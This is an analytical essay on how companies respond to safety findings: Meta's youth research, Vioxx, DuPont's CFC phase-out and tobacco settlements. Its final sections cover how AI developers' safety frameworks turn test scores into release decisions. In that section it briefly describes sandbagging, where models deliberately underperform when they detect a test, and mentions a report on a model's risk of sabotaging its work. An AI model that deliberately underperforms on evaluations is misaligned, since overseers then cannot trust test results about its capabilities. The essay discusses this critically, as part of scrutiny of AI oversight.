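In 2025 current and former Meta researchers gave Congress documents that they said showed lawyers screening, editing and sometimes blocking research on children's safety in the company's virtual-reality products. Guidance from November 2021, two months after the first articles based on Haugen's leak, suggested that researchers could reduce the risk of sensitive work by involving lawyers, so that legal privilege covered the work, and by avoiding words such as "illegal". In one interview in Germany, a teenager said that adults had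 sexually propositioned his younger brother in virtual reality. Two researchers said that their boss had the recording and notes of his account deleted.

Meta called this a false narrative built from a few examples. It said it had approved nearly 180 studies on social issues, including young people's safety, in its virtual-reality division since early 2022. It also said privacy law could require it to delete data about children under 13 collected without a parent's consent. That might explain the deletion in Germany but not the advice about wording. In October 2025 a judge in Washington, DC, ruled that Meta could not use legal privilege to withhold some documents about its research on teenagers, because its lawyers appeared to have advised staff to block or limit findings to reduce liability. Meta disagreed, saying the discussions were routine and nobody had deleted any findings.

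### What the courts have decided

In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded $6 million to a young woman who said she had become addicted to their platforms as a child. Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict* reports that a judge later refused to overturn the verdict, and Associated Press' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026) reports that Meta had appealed by July. Also in March, a New Mexico jury imposed a $375 million penalty on Meta after finding that it had put profit ahead of users' safety, according to Morris' *Meta reportedly paid 2 teens a combined $7 million*.

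A federal trial opened in August on the states' claims that Meta had known its apps endangered children and had hidden this from the public. Meta denied the claims. The two sides settled in the trial's second week, according to *Meta agrees to pay up to $18B* (Ashalem de Andres and Alacaci, 2026). About $12.7 billion would go to the states, and another $5.3 billion depended on TikTok and YouTube accepting similar terms. Florida refused to join. In October Meta also settled with two teenagers whose case was about to go to trial, according to *Meta settles with teen in social media depression trial* (The Korea Times, 2026). A New Mexico judge imposed a $25 billion penalty that month, but over data privacy and hate speech.

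The outcomes are weak evidence of whether Meta ended Project Mercury in bad faith. A company can design an app negligently without hiding research, and a settlement leaves the disputed facts undecided. The school districts' lawyers also chose which internal messages to quote in their filings. To judge Meta's explanation properly, outsiders would need the full study plan and whatever Meta wrote beforehand about when to stop the study.

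### Did the leak make Meta study less?

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, warned in October 2021 that attacking companies for studying their own effects would teach them that it was safer not to look. His argument resembles Polinsky and Shavell's, except that a leak rather than a law had forced the disclosure. He had an interest in making this argument, because it presented criticism of Meta as a threat to research.

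Project Mercury ended the year before the leak, so the leak can't explain its end. The best evidence that the leak changed later research is the November 2021 guidance and the researchers' testimony. The timing is consistent with such an effect, and the guidance matches the first two responses open to the heater company's lawyer. But the guidance shows only that Meta changed how staff conducted and described sensitive studies, which it could have done without running fewer of them. The researchers saw only part of the company, and some had left in dispute with their managers.

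Meta's figure of nearly 180 studies is evidence against a complete retreat from research, but it comes without a comparable figure from before the leak. It also leaves out studies that lawyers rejected and those that researchers never proposed because they expected a refusal. And it would count a survey about headset comfort for teenagers the same as a study of how often adults approach teenagers. So there is fairly good evidence that Meta became more guarded about its research, but only weak evidence that it did less.

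A better test would compare the proposals from before and after September 2021, including what each study set out to measure and why any of them stopped. Under the August settlement, which still needed a judge's approval, an independent auditor would get "expansive access to information and resources", according to NPR's *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial* (2026). The auditor would mainly check the new protections for children, but might also have enough access to make that comparison.

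## When institutions change course

Many reversals are partial, as when Meta agreed to change its apps while denying that it had hidden their harms. If the heater company finally responds to the scorched heaters, it could recall them, admit publicly that the switch sticks, restore the engineer who warned it to her role if it had sidelined her, and change its rules so that a failed safety test automatically delays the next launch. It could do any or all of these.

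An organisation can change its practice, admit that the finding was correct, or restore the person who reported it, and it often does only some of these. 3M stopped making PFOS while maintaining that its products were safe. Cigarette companies eventually admitted that smoking causes cancer but kept selling cigarettes. Morton Thiokol moved Allan McDonald out of his job after he told the Rogers Commission about the argument before Challenger's launch. When members of Congress objected, the company put him in charge of redesigning the booster joint.

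American law helps explain why companies recall or redesign products without admitting much. In federal courts, an injured customer generally can't use a later recall or redesign to prove that the company was negligent, but she can use the company's own statement that it knew the product was faulty. Suppose a heater company's recall costs $3 million and prevents $10 million of future claims, while admitting that it knew about the fault would add $20 million to the claims for past injuries. The company gains $7 million from the recall and would lose $20 million by explaining the reason for it, so its lawyers will probably advise it to call the recall a precaution.

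Five conditions might plausibly bring a reversal about:

- The finding becomes public, or opponents can obtain it in court.
- Evidence arrives that the institution had already agreed to treat as decisive.
- Reversing becomes cheaper.
- New people take over the decision.
- An outsider gains the power to compel a change.

The histories of Vioxx, CFCs and cigarettes are well enough documented to test them, at least roughly.

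### Merck and the comparison drug

Vioxx was a painkiller that Merck designed to be easier on the stomach than older drugs. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved it in May 1999, and Merck kept testing it. In a trial called VIGOR, about 8,000 people with rheumatoid arthritis took either a high dose of Vioxx or naproxen, an older painkiller. Nobody took a placebo. Sandra Kweder, an FDA official, explained at a Senate Finance Committee hearing that untreated patients would have suffered and left the study (*FDA, Merck and Vioxx*, 2004).

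The VIGOR trial ended in March 2000. Patients on Vioxx had about half as many serious stomach problems as patients on naproxen, but they had 20 heart attacks, against 4 in the naproxen group. Without a placebo group, the trial couldn't show whether Vioxx had caused heart attacks or naproxen had prevented them. Merck argued that naproxen had prevented them, since it makes blood less likely to clot, as aspirin does.

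Naproxen would have had to prevent 80% of heart attacks to account for the whole fivefold difference. Aspirin prevents roughly a third of them in people at high risk. But the fivefold ratio was based on only 24 heart attacks, and its 95% confidence interval ran from 1.7 to 20. At the low end, naproxen would have had to prevent only 40%. So a strong protective effect and some bad luck could have produced the result, although harm from Vioxx was at least as plausible. *Cardiovascular safety of rofecoxib (Vioxx)* reports that regulators in Australia and elsewhere accepted Merck's explanation, and argues that in retrospect somebody should have set up a way to investigate the risk further.

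The paper reporting VIGOR, published in November 2000, left out three of the 20 heart attacks. The journal's editors later recalculated the results in *Expression of Concern* (Curfman, Morrissey and Drazen, 2005). The omission had lowered the ratio from 5 to 4.25 and made the danger look confined to patients who should have been taking aspirin for their hearts, because all three missing cases were among the other patients. A memo that emerged in lawsuits against Merck showed that at least two of the paper's authors had known about the three heart attacks more than four months before publication.

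Ted Mayer, a lawyer for Merck, defended the company in a published response to *What have we learnt from Vioxx?* (2007). Krumholz, Ross and colleagues, who wrote the paper, had all worked as consultants for people suing Merck. Mayer said that the three heart attacks happened after the study's cut-off date, that Merck had presented them at a public FDA meeting in February 2001, and that the journal's editor had known of them since that August. The editors agreed that they had known since 2001. Mayer's letter doesn't answer their complaint that, until they saw the memo, they had believed the study's researchers learned of the cases too late to include them.

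Merck mostly discounted the heart findings in public but did not hide them. Its May 2001 press release claimed a "favorable cardiovascular safety profile" for Vioxx, a claim the FDA called "simply incomprehensible", according to the consumer guide Worst Pills, Best Pills. In a warning letter that September, the agency said Merck's promotion minimised VIGOR's findings, BioCentury's *FDA warns Merck on Vioxx promotion* (2001) reported. It also said no adequate, well-controlled studies supported the naproxen theory, according to California Healthline's *FDA Warns Merck about ‘Misleading’ Arthritis Drug Ads*. Kenneth Frazier, Merck's general counsel, later replied in HarrisMartin's *Merck Defends Actions Prior to Vioxx Recall* that the letter dealt with particular promotional activities and did not state that Vioxx caused heart problems.

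The FDA received the VIGOR results in June 2000, but the Vioxx label did not mention them until April 2002. David Graham, an FDA epidemiologist, told the Senate Finance Committee that the new label had no effect on how often doctors prescribed the high dose.

### Four days in September

Meanwhile, Merck was testing whether Vioxx could prevent bowel polyps. In this trial, APPROVe, 1,287 people took a standard dose of Vioxx and 1,299 took a placebo, so naproxen could not explain any difference between them. Bresalier, Sandler and colleagues (2005) reported in *Cardiovascular Events Associated with Rofecoxib in a Colorectal Adenoma Chemoprevention Trial* that 46 people on Vioxx had a heart attack, stroke or other confirmed clotting event, compared with 26 on placebo. Adjusted for time in the trial, the risk was 1.92 times as high on Vioxx (95% confidence interval 1.19 to 3.11). That is about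 one extra event for every 140 people taking Vioxx for a year. Ten people died in each group.

An outside safety board recommended stopping the trial about two months early. On 27 September 2004, Merck asked to meet the FDA, and on 30 September it withdrew Vioxx worldwide. News On 6 reported that Merck's chief executive, Raymond Gilmartin, told the Senate the company had acted within four days of learning the results.

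Merck withdrew Vioxx voluntarily. The FDA's *Vioxx (rofecoxib) Questions and Answers* (2004) described the decision as independent of the agency, and Merck said it could probably have kept the drug on sale with a new label. Vioxx had brought in $2.5 billion in 2003, and PBS (2004) reported that news of the withdrawal cut Merck's market value by about $26 billion. However, sales had already fallen 18% in the second quarter of 2004, partly because of safety concerns, according to The Vindicator's *ARTHRITIS DRUG Merck recalls Vioxx; stock price plunges*.

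Merck had spent four years arguing that naproxen made VIGOR misleading and that comparisons with placebo showed no extra risk. It had never promised to withdraw Vioxx if a placebo trial went badly, and APPROVe had no formal stopping rule. But Merck's argument implied that extra risk compared with placebo would be evidence against the drug, and once APPROVe found that risk, the argument was hard to maintain. This seems the best explanation for why Merck withdrew Vioxx so quickly after such a long delay.

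The discovery was partly luck. Topol (2004), in *Failing the Public Health*, complained that the risk came to light only "by happenstance", in a trial about polyps. Kweder credited the FDA's insistence that Merck monitor heart risks in its long trials. Both are partly right, since the trial had another purpose but its plan included a committee of outside experts to review every suspected heart attack and stroke.

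Merck then admitted as little as it could, saying that the extra risk appeared only after 18 months of use. That would have ruled out claims from people who had taken Vioxx for less time. In APPROVe, the Vioxx group had 22 events in the first 18 months against 20 on placebo, and 24 against 6 afterwards. Bresalier and colleagues had split the data this way only after seeing them. In 2006 the journal published a correction because the statistical test behind the 18-month claim was not the planned one, which gave a weaker result.

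In 2007 Merck agreed to pay $4.85 billion to settle tens of thousands of claims. It did not admit fault or concede that Vioxx had injured anyone, according to Reuters' *Merck agrees to pay $4.85 billion in Vioxx settlement*. By Mayer's count, Merck had won more than two-thirds of the cases juries had decided by early that year. It had also waited until the deadline for suing had passed in 42 states, as The New York Sun's *Merck Agrees to $4.85 Billion Settlement* noted, so a settlement would attract few new claimants.

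Merck pleaded guilty in 2011 to promoting Vioxx for rheumatoid arthritis before the FDA had approved that use. It also settled claims that it had misled people about the drug's heart risks, but the Justice Department's *U.S. Pharmaceutical Company Merck Sharp & Dohme Sentenced* lists these only as allegations. The agreement also put the company's conduct under outside monitoring, so that part of the reversal came from the government.

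The people who had warned about Vioxx gained little from this. Senator Charles Grassley, who chaired the hearing, said that the Stanford physician Gurkirpal Singh would describe threats from Merck over concerns he raised as its consultant. Grassley also said that the FDA's acting head had criticised Graham to reporters the night before, after asking him earlier that month to consider helping improve the agency's drug safety work. The criticism came soon after the FDA announced a new procedure for dissenting scientists, under which a panel would review each dispute within 30 days.

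### DuPont's promise about CFCs

Manufacturers once used chemicals called chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators, air conditioners and spray cans. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued that CFCs drift into the upper atmosphere and release chlorine, which destroys the ozone that shields the ground from ultraviolet light. DuPont, the world's largest CFC producer, couldn't suppress this finding because outsiders had published it, but it had a large business to protect.

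DuPont told Congress in 1974, and newspaper readers in 1975, that it would stop making CFCs if reputable evidence showed that they endangered health. It didn't say what would count as reputable evidence or who would judge. In 1979 the US National Academy of Sciences estimated that continued emissions would eventually destroy about 16.5% of the ozone, but by 1984 its estimate was only 2% to 4%. DuPont could fairly say that the forecasts were unstable, but it had kept making CFCs even when the predicted loss was highest.

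In 1985 British scientists reported that ozone over Antarctica was thinning drastically every spring. Two years later governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which would halve CFC production by the end of the century. In February 1988 three US senators reminded DuPont of its promise. DuPont's chairman, Richard Heckert, replied on 4 March that the evidence did not call for dramatic cuts.

On 15 March the Ozone Trends Panel, a group of more than 100 scientists that NASA had convened, reported that ozone over much of the Northern Hemisphere had fallen by 1.7% to 3% since 1969. It also tied the Antarctic losses to CFCs. The panel's ozone figures were measurements, whereas the Academy's had been forecasts. One of DuPont's scientists had taken part in the panel's work. On 24 March DuPont announced that it would phase out CFCs altogether.

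Some critics think DuPont acted mainly for money. CFCs made up only about 2% of its sales, and the Montreal Protocol would soon restrict its competitors as well. DuPont had looked for substitutes in the 1970s, found they would cost several times as much, and cut back the research when regulation seemed less likely. A treaty that made CFCs scarce would create demand for the more expensive substitutes.

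The dates suggest that this explanation is incomplete. The treaty and the market for substitutes already existed on 4 March, when Heckert refused, and only the panel's report was new by 24 March. The money probably explains why DuPont could afford to keep its promise, while the report probably explains why it did so that month. In 1979, with no treaty and no affordable substitute, the same report might not have been enough.

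The phase-out took years. DuPont planned to stop making CFCs for the American market by the end of 1994, but the Environmental Protection Agency asked it to continue for another year so people could recharge the air conditioners in older cars. The company accepted the panel's conclusions without saying that it should have acted sooner. Molina and Rowland shared the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1995.

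### Liggett breaks ranks

In 1961 a consulting firm told its client Liggett, the smallest of the big American cigarette companies, that tobacco contained substances that caused and promoted cancer. In the 1970s Liggett's own chemists made a cigarette whose tar produced far fewer tumours in mice. The company never sold it. James Mold, who had helped run the project, testified in 1988 that the company's lawyers feared selling it would imply that ordinary cigarettes were dangerous. Liggett denied that this was the reason.

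For decades, smokers who sued tobacco companies lost, usually because jurors thought smoking had been the smokers' own choice. In 1994 Mississippi sued to recover what it had spent on treating sick smokers. The companies couldn't use their best defence, because the state wasn't responsible for the smokers' choices. Other states also sued, and their lawyers could demand the companies' internal documents.

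Liggett had about 2% of the market and was short of money, so a single large defeat in court could have bankrupted it. In March 1996 it became the first cigarette company to settle, reaching agreements with five states and with lawyers bringing a class action for smokers. Its owner, the financier Bennett LeBow, also wanted to settle because he was trying to gain control of the much larger RJR Nabisco, which owned R. J. Reynolds. The terms could have protected Reynolds too if the companies had merged.

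Liggett went much further in March 1997, when it settled with 22 states. It agreed to hand over documents, cooperate against the other companies and pay a quarter of its pre-tax profits for 25 years. It also said publicly that smoking causes cancer and other diseases, and that nicotine is addictive. Three years earlier, its chief executive had denied to Congress that nicotine was addictive. The evidence about smoking had hardly changed in between. The larger companies went to court to stop Liggett from releasing records of their joint legal meetings.

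The larger companies settled too, but on different terms. In November 1998 they agreed to pay 46 states about $206 billion over 25 years, having already promised about $40 billion to the other four. They accepted limits on advertising, closed two organisations that had promoted the industry's view of the science, and put millions of pages of documents online, but admitted no wrongdoing. They also raised the price of a pack by 45 cents, so smokers paid much of the cost of the settlements.

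Philip Morris acknowledged the medical consensus that smoking causes cancer on its website in October 1999, and accepted the following year that smoking is addictive. It had already settled with every state, so the admission could no longer hurt it in those cases, although individual smokers were still suing. Philip Morris never reopened Victor DeNoble's laboratory. In 1997, as part of negotiations with the states, Brown & Williamson dropped its lawsuit against Jeffrey Wigand, its former research chief, who had spoken out about the company.

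### New managers and old projects

All three companies reversed course without changing leaders. Heckert ran DuPont on both 4 and 24 March, Gilmartin had led Merck since 1994, and LeBow had controlled Liggett since 1986. But research on failing loans and projects suggests that a change of leadership often helps.

The best evidence again comes from banks. Barry Staw, Sigal Barsade and Kenneth Koput (1997) followed 132 California banks for nine years. After senior managers left, the banks set aside more money for bad loans and wrote more of them off. That fits the idea that people defend their own decisions. But new managers also benefit from writing off old loans, since they can blame the losses on their predecessors and make their own later results look better.

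William Boulding, Ruskin Morgan and Richard Staelin (1997) compared several remedies in experiments where managers had to decide whether to drop a failing new product. Better information did little. Managers were more willing to stop if they had committed beforehand to a rule for stopping, or if somebody new made the decision. An experiment can't reproduce the attachment a manager forms to a product over a career, but committing to a rule beforehand resembles what happened at DuPont, where the senators could hold the company to an old promise.

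Leaders can also abandon their own projects if someone gives them an acceptable way out. Denver's new airport could not open for well over a year because its automated baggage system kept jamming and damaging luggage. In 1994 the mayor, Wellington Webb, brought in a German engineering firm to assess the system. He then paid about $50 million for a conventional system of carts and conveyor belts as a backup, which let the airport open in February 1995. Ramiro Montealegre and Mark Keil, who studied the case, thought that finding a workable alternative was one of the main steps in giving up a failing project.

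The Shoreham nuclear plant on Long Island is a more expensive example. The local utility planned to spend about $75 million on it and ended up spending more than $5 billion. Local officials then refused to take part in evacuation planning, so the plant couldn't easily get a licence. The utility gave it up in 1989 in a deal that let New York State take it over for one dollar and let the company raise its electricity prices. The utility had already spent the money whatever it decided, but its managers and shareholders still needed terms they could accept for abandoning the plant.

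### What the cases have in common

| Institution | Finding | Reversal | Years between | Trigger | What it admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merck | March 2000: five times as many heart attacks on Vioxx as on naproxen | September 2004: withdrew Vioxx | 4.5 | Its own trial against a placebo | A higher risk after 18 months of use, but no fault |
| DuPont | June 1974: outside chemists argued that CFCs destroy ozone | March 1988: promised to end production | 14 | The Ozone Trends Panel | That the evidence now justified a phase-out |
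| Liggett | March 1961: consultants reported cancer-causing substances in tobacco | March 1997: changed its public position | 36 | Lawsuits by the states | That smoking causes cancer and is addictive |
| Philip Morris | 1961: its research head identified carcinogens in smoke | October 1999: changed its public position | 38 | Settlements with the states and the release of documents | The medical consensus on cancer, but no wrongdoing |

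Publicity didn't bring about any of these reversals quickly. Anyone could read about the heart attacks in VIGOR from November 2000, and about CFCs and ozone from 1974. Internal documents did more to produce settlements and admissions. They strengthened the states' bargaining position against the tobacco companies, but the memo about the three missing heart attacks reached the journal's editors more than a year after Merck withdrew Vioxx.

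Companies seem to change course faster when they receive evidence of a kind they had already accepted as a fair test. Merck acted within four days of receiving such evidence and DuPont within nine. It isn't necessary, though, because Liggett changed its position without any important new evidence about smoking. A company that has promised to act on such evidence can also delay for a long time if nobody says in advance what result would count. DuPont's promise had no effect for more than thirteen years.

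A change in cost is the condition most likely to be necessary, but partly because this is close to a truism. Any company that reverses voluntarily must have come to prefer reversing to carrying on. The claim is informative only if it means that reversing itself became cheaper beforehand. It did for DuPont, once a treaty bound its rivals too, and for Liggett, which was offered terms it could afford. This is doubtful for Merck, because withdrawing Vioxx was extremely expensive and the main change that September was in the cost of continuing to sell it.

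Outside compulsion mattered most where a company stood to lose its main business. Cigarette companies could not phase out cigarettes without giving up that business, and none of them admitted much until the states sued. Merck and DuPont, by contrast, each had many other products. Compulsion also led to most of the rule changes, including the limits on tobacco advertising and the monitoring of Merck.

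In each of the three histories, a safety board, a scientific panel or a group of state governments that the company did not control also delivered a judgement or demand that the company couldn't edit. This isn't among the five conditions. It may be important, but it is easy to find something in common among three stories after reading them, and other cases would have to confirm it.

Three cases can show that a condition isn't necessary for a reversal, but they can't establish that it is. A single reversal under an unchanged leader is enough to show that new leadership isn't essential. But even if a condition were present in only 37% of all reversals, three reversals picked at random would all have it about 5% of the time. These three weren't picked at random, and because they all ended in a reversal, they provide no evidence about companies that met the same conditions and never changed course.

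In March 1997, the larger cigarette companies faced the same evidence and similar lawsuits as Liggett, but refused to admit anything. Liggett differed mainly in its size, its finances and its owner's plans, which gives a little support to the view that cost mattered.

Bresalier and colleagues noted that a similar polyp trial of Celebrex, Pfizer's rival to Vioxx, had found 2.3 times the risk of serious heart problems compared with placebo. Pfizer kept Celebrex on sale with a stronger warning. In February 2005 a panel of FDA advisers voted 17 to 15 that Vioxx could return to the market, but it never did. A trial of about 24,000 patients later found that moderate doses of Celebrex were no worse for the heart than naproxen or ibuprofen. The two companies made opposite decisions on similar evidence, and it isn't obvious that the one that withdrew its drug chose better.

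## How test results enter an AI release decision

DuPont could delay keeping its promise about CFCs partly because nobody had agreed which result would require it to act. Many developers of the most capable AI models have tried to settle that question in advance by publishing a *safety framework*, a policy on which test results require which safeguards or a halt. Most frameworks contain *capability thresholds*, levels of dangerous ability at which the developer has to strengthen its safeguards.

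OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework Version 2* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. In May, OpenAI (2026) still called it the foundation of its approach. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect in July. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026), which applies to Google DeepMind's models, dates from April.

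Suppose a developer plans to launch a model in three weeks. Its testers want to know whether the model could help someone with a basic science education make a known biological weapon, so they give it 100 questions about laboratory work. They agreed beforehand to treat a score of 60 or higher as a warning, and the model scores 64. That result has to reach the people who make the *release decision*, which covers whether to release the model, when, to whom and with what safeguards.

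### Getting a score

The developer has a score for biological weapons only because someone thought they were worth testing for. OpenAI's first framework also had a threshold for models that could persuade almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interests. The 2025 version dropped persuasion, as Goldman and Kahn reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025). OpenAI argued that persuasion did not meet its criteria because the framework was for severe harms, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, accepted that society would have to deal with much of the problem but didn't think this excused OpenAI. OpenAI can still study persuasion under its other policies, but no result would trigger a safeguard under the framework. Google's framework still covers harmful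 manipulation. OpenAI also had no release test for flattery when it updated GPT-4o the month it revised the framework.

Few developers promise to look for dangers that aren't already on their lists. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2026) scored 12 companies' frameworks on 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A framework got 0% on a criterion it did not mention and 100% for an exemplary commitment, and firm promises scored higher than phrases such as "may consider". One researcher gave each score and two others checked it. Nine companies scored 0% on looking for unknown kinds of risk, and the other three scored no more than 10%.

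The score might also come from an earlier version of the model than the one released, since developers often keep training a model while testers work on it. Google requires a full assessment before it first releases a new frontier model to outsiders. It repeats the assessment for a later version only if the model has become materially more capable and Google believes the change could undermine its reasons for accepting the risk. Google compares each version with the last one it fully assessed, which should stop small changes from adding up unnoticed, although Google itself judges whether a change is large enough to matter.

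A low score may only mean that the testers didn't try hard enough. Drawing out what a model can do is called *elicitation*, and it can greatly affect the score. If a model answers a hard question correctly 10% of the time, a user who can recognise a correct answer has a 65% chance of getting one in ten attempts. Anthropic admitted in October 2024 that some of its tests had left out basic techniques, including taking the best of several answers, though it thought the risk of seriously underestimating its models was low. Models may also do worse on purpose when they detect a test, which researchers call *sandbagging*. Under OpenAI's framework, testers who find this must use a method that overcomes it or assume a cautiously high score.

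Testers can also run out of time. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time it gave staff and outside groups to test models from months to days. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* also mentions reports that the company had significantly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the process more efficient. In its new framework, published a few days after the Financial Times report, OpenAI also argued for automated tests that could keep up with frequent releases, backed by occasional deeper checks.

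OpenAI's reply is reasonable for a fixed list of questions, which a computer can run overnight. It is less convincing for abilities that people discover only by working with a model for weeks. If testers find a danger even a day after launch, the company has to justify withdrawing a product that people already use, rather than delaying its release. Rushing can also make the tests worse. Anthropic finished one round of testing three days late in 2024 and then lengthened the interval between rounds from three months to six, saying that the shorter interval had led to hurried work.

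### Reading the score against a threshold

A score of 64 is above the warning level, but it doesn't show whether the model has crossed a capability threshold, because most thresholds are defined in words. For example, a model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold in biology if it gives a novice "meaningful" help in making a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. Someone has to decide whether 64 correct answers amount to meaningful help.

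Google sets "alert thresholds" to warn that a model may soon reach a critical level. If a model passes one but Google judges that the model is still far from the critical level and the risk is acceptable, Google may respond in part by updating the threshold. The developer in the example might raise its warning level from 60 to 70. That could be sensible, because a test may be easier than its designers thought. But it also resembles how NASA accepted more O-ring damage each time the shuttle came back safely. Google's framework also allows it to make the thresholds more cautious if AI is improving too fast for the safety margin. Outsiders would need to know how often Google makes each kind of change.

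A company may also remove a threshold. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, included specific thresholds in a draft framework in February 2025. It released its Grok 4 model in July and published the final framework, without those thresholds, in August. Stelling and colleagues noted that Grok 4's results on cyberattack tests were above the draft's limits. xAI had never adopted the draft as policy, and the order of events does not show why it removed the thresholds.

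Anthropic has revised its threshold for AI that automates AI research twice since February 2026. A model crosses it if it could replace all of the company's researchers and research engineers at a competitive cost. Anthropic would also consider it crossed if AI progress had doubled in speed, probably because of automation, and seemed likely to accelerate further. In the July revision, Anthropic clarified that steady progress doesn't count, even if it would have been much slower without AI. For example, if human research alone would now advance AI half as fast as before, and AI tools brought the pace back to normal, the threshold wouldn't be crossed even though the tools had doubled the rate of progress.

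Anthropic reasoned that in such a case the old trend might continue, whereas the threshold is meant to catch a runaway acceleration. It published the change with this explanation, so others can dispute it. The revision also affects when outside review of Anthropic's risk assessments is compulsory, because crossing the threshold is one of the conditions for that review.

Developers can also change the safeguards that a threshold requires. On 14 May 2025 Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers that its next level of security had to stop. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, its first model under that level. Anthropic argued that the few employees who could steal a model added little to the risk, since outsiders were more likely to misuse one by getting around its safeguards.

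In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed an earlier version of the AI research threshold. It admitted that ruling this out had required assessments "more subjective than we would like", and it published a separate report on the risk that the model might sabotage its work. Google's framework also says that its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis". Both companies are honest about relying on judgment, but doing so makes it easier to set aside an unwelcome result.

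Judgement can also favour caution. In July 2025 OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web and operate a computer for its user. The company said it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but it still treated the model as High in biology and chemistry and applied the safeguards for that level. Under the earlier decision rule, the probability was uncertain, but the possible loss was enormous and the precaution was a fairly small burden, since OpenAI could still launch on schedule with extra monitoring and more refusals. Caution is harder when it means giving up a launch, as OpenAI reportedly did with GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026.

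### Who decides, and what the board sees

At OpenAI, the score of 64 would go into a report for the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of senior staff that recommends safeguards. The company's leaders can accept or reject the group's advice, or decide without it. A board committee oversees these decisions. The board committee can demand reports and reverse a decision, but it first has to know there is something to ask about.

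Anthropic's experts write a *Risk Report* every three to six months and collect criticism of it from colleagues. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what to do about development and release. They do not have to send the report and the criticism to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps choose the board, until after they have decided. The board and the trust must also approve the report if a decision to go ahead rests largely on the argument that other companies' models are already dangerous.

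Version 2.0 of Google's framework named three internal councils responsible for reviewing risks. According to Stelling and colleagues, Version 3.0 replaced them with an "appropriate governance function", which made it harder for outsiders to know who was accountable. Version 3.1 added a section on governance, but *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside assessment, calls the section thin.

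Leaders who launch despite the 64 might still tell the board that testing went well. Anthropic's rule on sending staff criticism to the board makes this harder, and under a similar rule, Challenger's launch officials might have learned that Thiokol's engineers objected. But the board receives the criticism after the decision, so it would have to reverse a plan already under way.

### What outsiders get to read

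Developers usually release a new model with a *system card* that reports its tests and safeguards. OpenAI commits to publishing the scope of its testing, the results and its reasons for release, but only for "major deployments". A company can leave a test out of even a long card if it finds the result awkward, and readers who never knew about the test won't notice the omission.

| Criterion in the SaferAI study | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
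|---|---|---|---|
| Overall score | 34% | 33% | 20% |
| Thresholds described in words | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| Outside audit | 75% | 50% | 10% |
| Sharing test results | 77% | 64% | 43% |
| Letting outside testers report without suppression | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Anthropic scored highest on sharing test results because it promised summaries for the public and its staff and fuller reports for its board. Google said only that it would aim to inform governments if a model reached a critical level and posed a material risk to public safety. The median overall score was 18%, but a company that copied the best commitment on each criterion from the other frameworks would have scored 54%.

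Stelling and colleagues scored companies on what they promise, so a company's score doesn't change if it publishes more than it has to or breaks a promise. xAI, for example, had committed to sharing test results but released Grok 4 without a model card and published one the following month.

In the study, all 12 companies scored 0% on committing to let outside evaluators write their reports independently and without suppression. These evaluators depend on the developer for access to the model and may fear losing it if they publish something unwelcome. The study does not show that any developer has suppressed such a report.

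The study scored the May 2025 version of Anthropic's policy, which has since moved closer to such a promise. Under the July 2026 version, outside reviewers of a Risk Report must keep certain information confidential but can otherwise publish what they like, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them. Reviewers can't have a financial interest in the company, and the trust must approve them.

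A review is compulsory only if the trust asks for one, or if a model has crossed the AI research threshold and the public report leaves out too much for readers to judge its conclusions. The rule also covers only comments on Anthropic's own report, not every outside test of a model. OpenAI's framework is the one that scored 0%, and the outside assessment of the latest version of Google's framework still found limited external accountability.

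### Anthropic's promise to pause

GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, committed the company to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable.

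Anthropic (2026) replaced that version on 24 February with a policy that no longer contained a general promise to pause. It argued that the danger to society depends on what every developer does, so pausing alone could make the world less safe, because the least careful companies would set the pace and Anthropic could no longer do safety research on the most capable models. It conceded that this situation had not yet arisen.

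Careless rivals alone don't show that Anthropic would increase total risk by pausing. Suppose Anthropic's models add 1 point of risk and two rivals add 3 points each, for a total of 7. If Anthropic pauses and nothing else changes, the total falls to 6. Pausing increases the total only if it raises the rivals' combined risk by more than 1 point, perhaps because they no longer benefit from Anthropic's research or its influence on industry standards. For example, if each rival's risk rises to 3.6, the total becomes 7.2. Nobody can measure these effects well, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in concluding that it should continue.

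Anthropic still promises to delay its most capable models in two situations. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon catch up, it promises to delay for as long as it believes it has a significant lead. It also promises to delay if it has strong evidence that all its relevant competitors have strong safety measures that it has yet to match. It promises no delay in the more likely case, where it has several close competitors with mixed safeguards. In April 2026 it clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate, but this is not a commitment that outsiders can hold it to.

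The frameworks of OpenAI, Google and Meta also allow companies to measure risk against competitors in some form. Stelling and colleagues described a wider concern that if one company lowers its standards, the others can lower theirs and still claim to add little extra risk. But the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, has pointed out that fixed thresholds can put careful companies at a disadvantage.

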